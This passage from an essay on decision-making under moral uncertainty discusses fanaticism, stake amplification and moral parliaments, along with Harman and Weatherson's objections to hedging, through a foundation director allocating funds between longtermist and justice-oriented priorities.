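Some of these changes are too abrupt to be reasonable. On the present-welfare theory, capability work scores 5.6 at a risk of 1.4% and 6.4 at a risk of 1.6%, while structural work scores 6 at both. The two kinds of work are almost equally good in either case, but if she follows the most likely theory, this small change moves her whole budget from structural work to capability work. With diminishing returns, the same change raises capability work's best share on that theory only from 47% to 53%.

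### When an unlikely theory decides everything

Unadjusted expected choiceworthiness lets a theory with high enough stakes dominate the decision, even if the director thinks it is probably false. This is the moral version of fanaticism. In the example, that theory is longtermism, but it could be another.

Baker points out that any moral theory has *amplifications*, which are theories with the same verdicts and the same reasons for them but higher stakes. Suppose the director moves a tenth of a percentage point of her credence from the justice theory to an amplification of it on which everything matters a million times more. Capability work scores 2 million on this amplification and structural work scores 8 million. The expected scores become about 2,203 for capability work and 8,007 for structural work, so structural work now has the higher score. Someone who uses high stakes to defend longtermism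 therefore has to explain why a theory of justice couldn't have even higher stakes.

The director could reply that her credence in such an extreme theory is much lower than one in a thousand. But Baker argues that she can't know that every such theory is false. An amplified theory gives the same verdicts as the original and explains them equally well, so she has little except raw intuition to tell the two apart. MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism is also a problem for decisions under factual uncertainty, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. One proposed solution is to limit how much value an outcome can have. Baker objects that this helps only if the director is certain that every theory without such a limit is false.

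A moral parliament is less vulnerable, because higher stakes don't give a theory more delegates. So if one decision has far higher stakes than another under some theory, that theory's delegates can use the difference only by trading votes, which requires the parliament to consider the decisions together.

### Whether moral uncertainty matters at all

The philosophers Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject all of these methods. They think the director ought to do what the true moral theory requires, whatever her credences. On their view, if justice really comes first, a foundation that gives most of its money to preventing extinction acts wrongly, even if it followed one of the methods perfectly.

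Harman argues that a false moral belief doesn't excuse a wrong action, because someone who believes a wrong act is morally required already cares too little about the features that make it wrong. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse, since a murderer may be certain he is right. But they think someone who has honestly done her best to find the right answer has done all we can expect of her.

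Weatherson starts with an example about self-interest. Bob can stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows the art is beautiful and that it won't move him, but he thinks there is a small chance that seeing beauty is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going home. If uncertainty about what is good for him gives Bob no reason to visit the gallery, uncertainty about morality may give the director no reason to hedge.

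MacAskill and colleagues answer that visiting the gallery takes time Bob could enjoy in other ways. They change the example so that he has two equally long and easy routes home, one of which passes beautiful buildings. It then seems sensible to take that route, just in case.

They also compare moral uncertainty with uncertainty about mathematics. The thousandth digit of π is fixed, but someone who hasn't worked it out can reasonably pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7. Similarly, even if the true moral theory could not have been false, the director can reasonably take account of not knowing which theory it is.

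She may be unsure how bad extinction would be without knowing whether her doubt is moral or factual. She may doubt that people who never exist can lose anything, which is a moral doubt, or that humanity would last much longer anyway, which is a factual one. Harman and Weatherson's views allow her to hedge against the factual doubt but not the moral one, so she would have to find out which she has before setting her budget. MacAskill and colleagues find this kind of result bizarre, because the same doubt about what to do would call for different decisions depending on its source.

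Even if Harman and Weatherson are right, a government has another reason to divide its effort. Its taxpayers are divided among the director's three theories. A minister who is certain that one theory is true may still think fairness to those who reject it requires a compromise.
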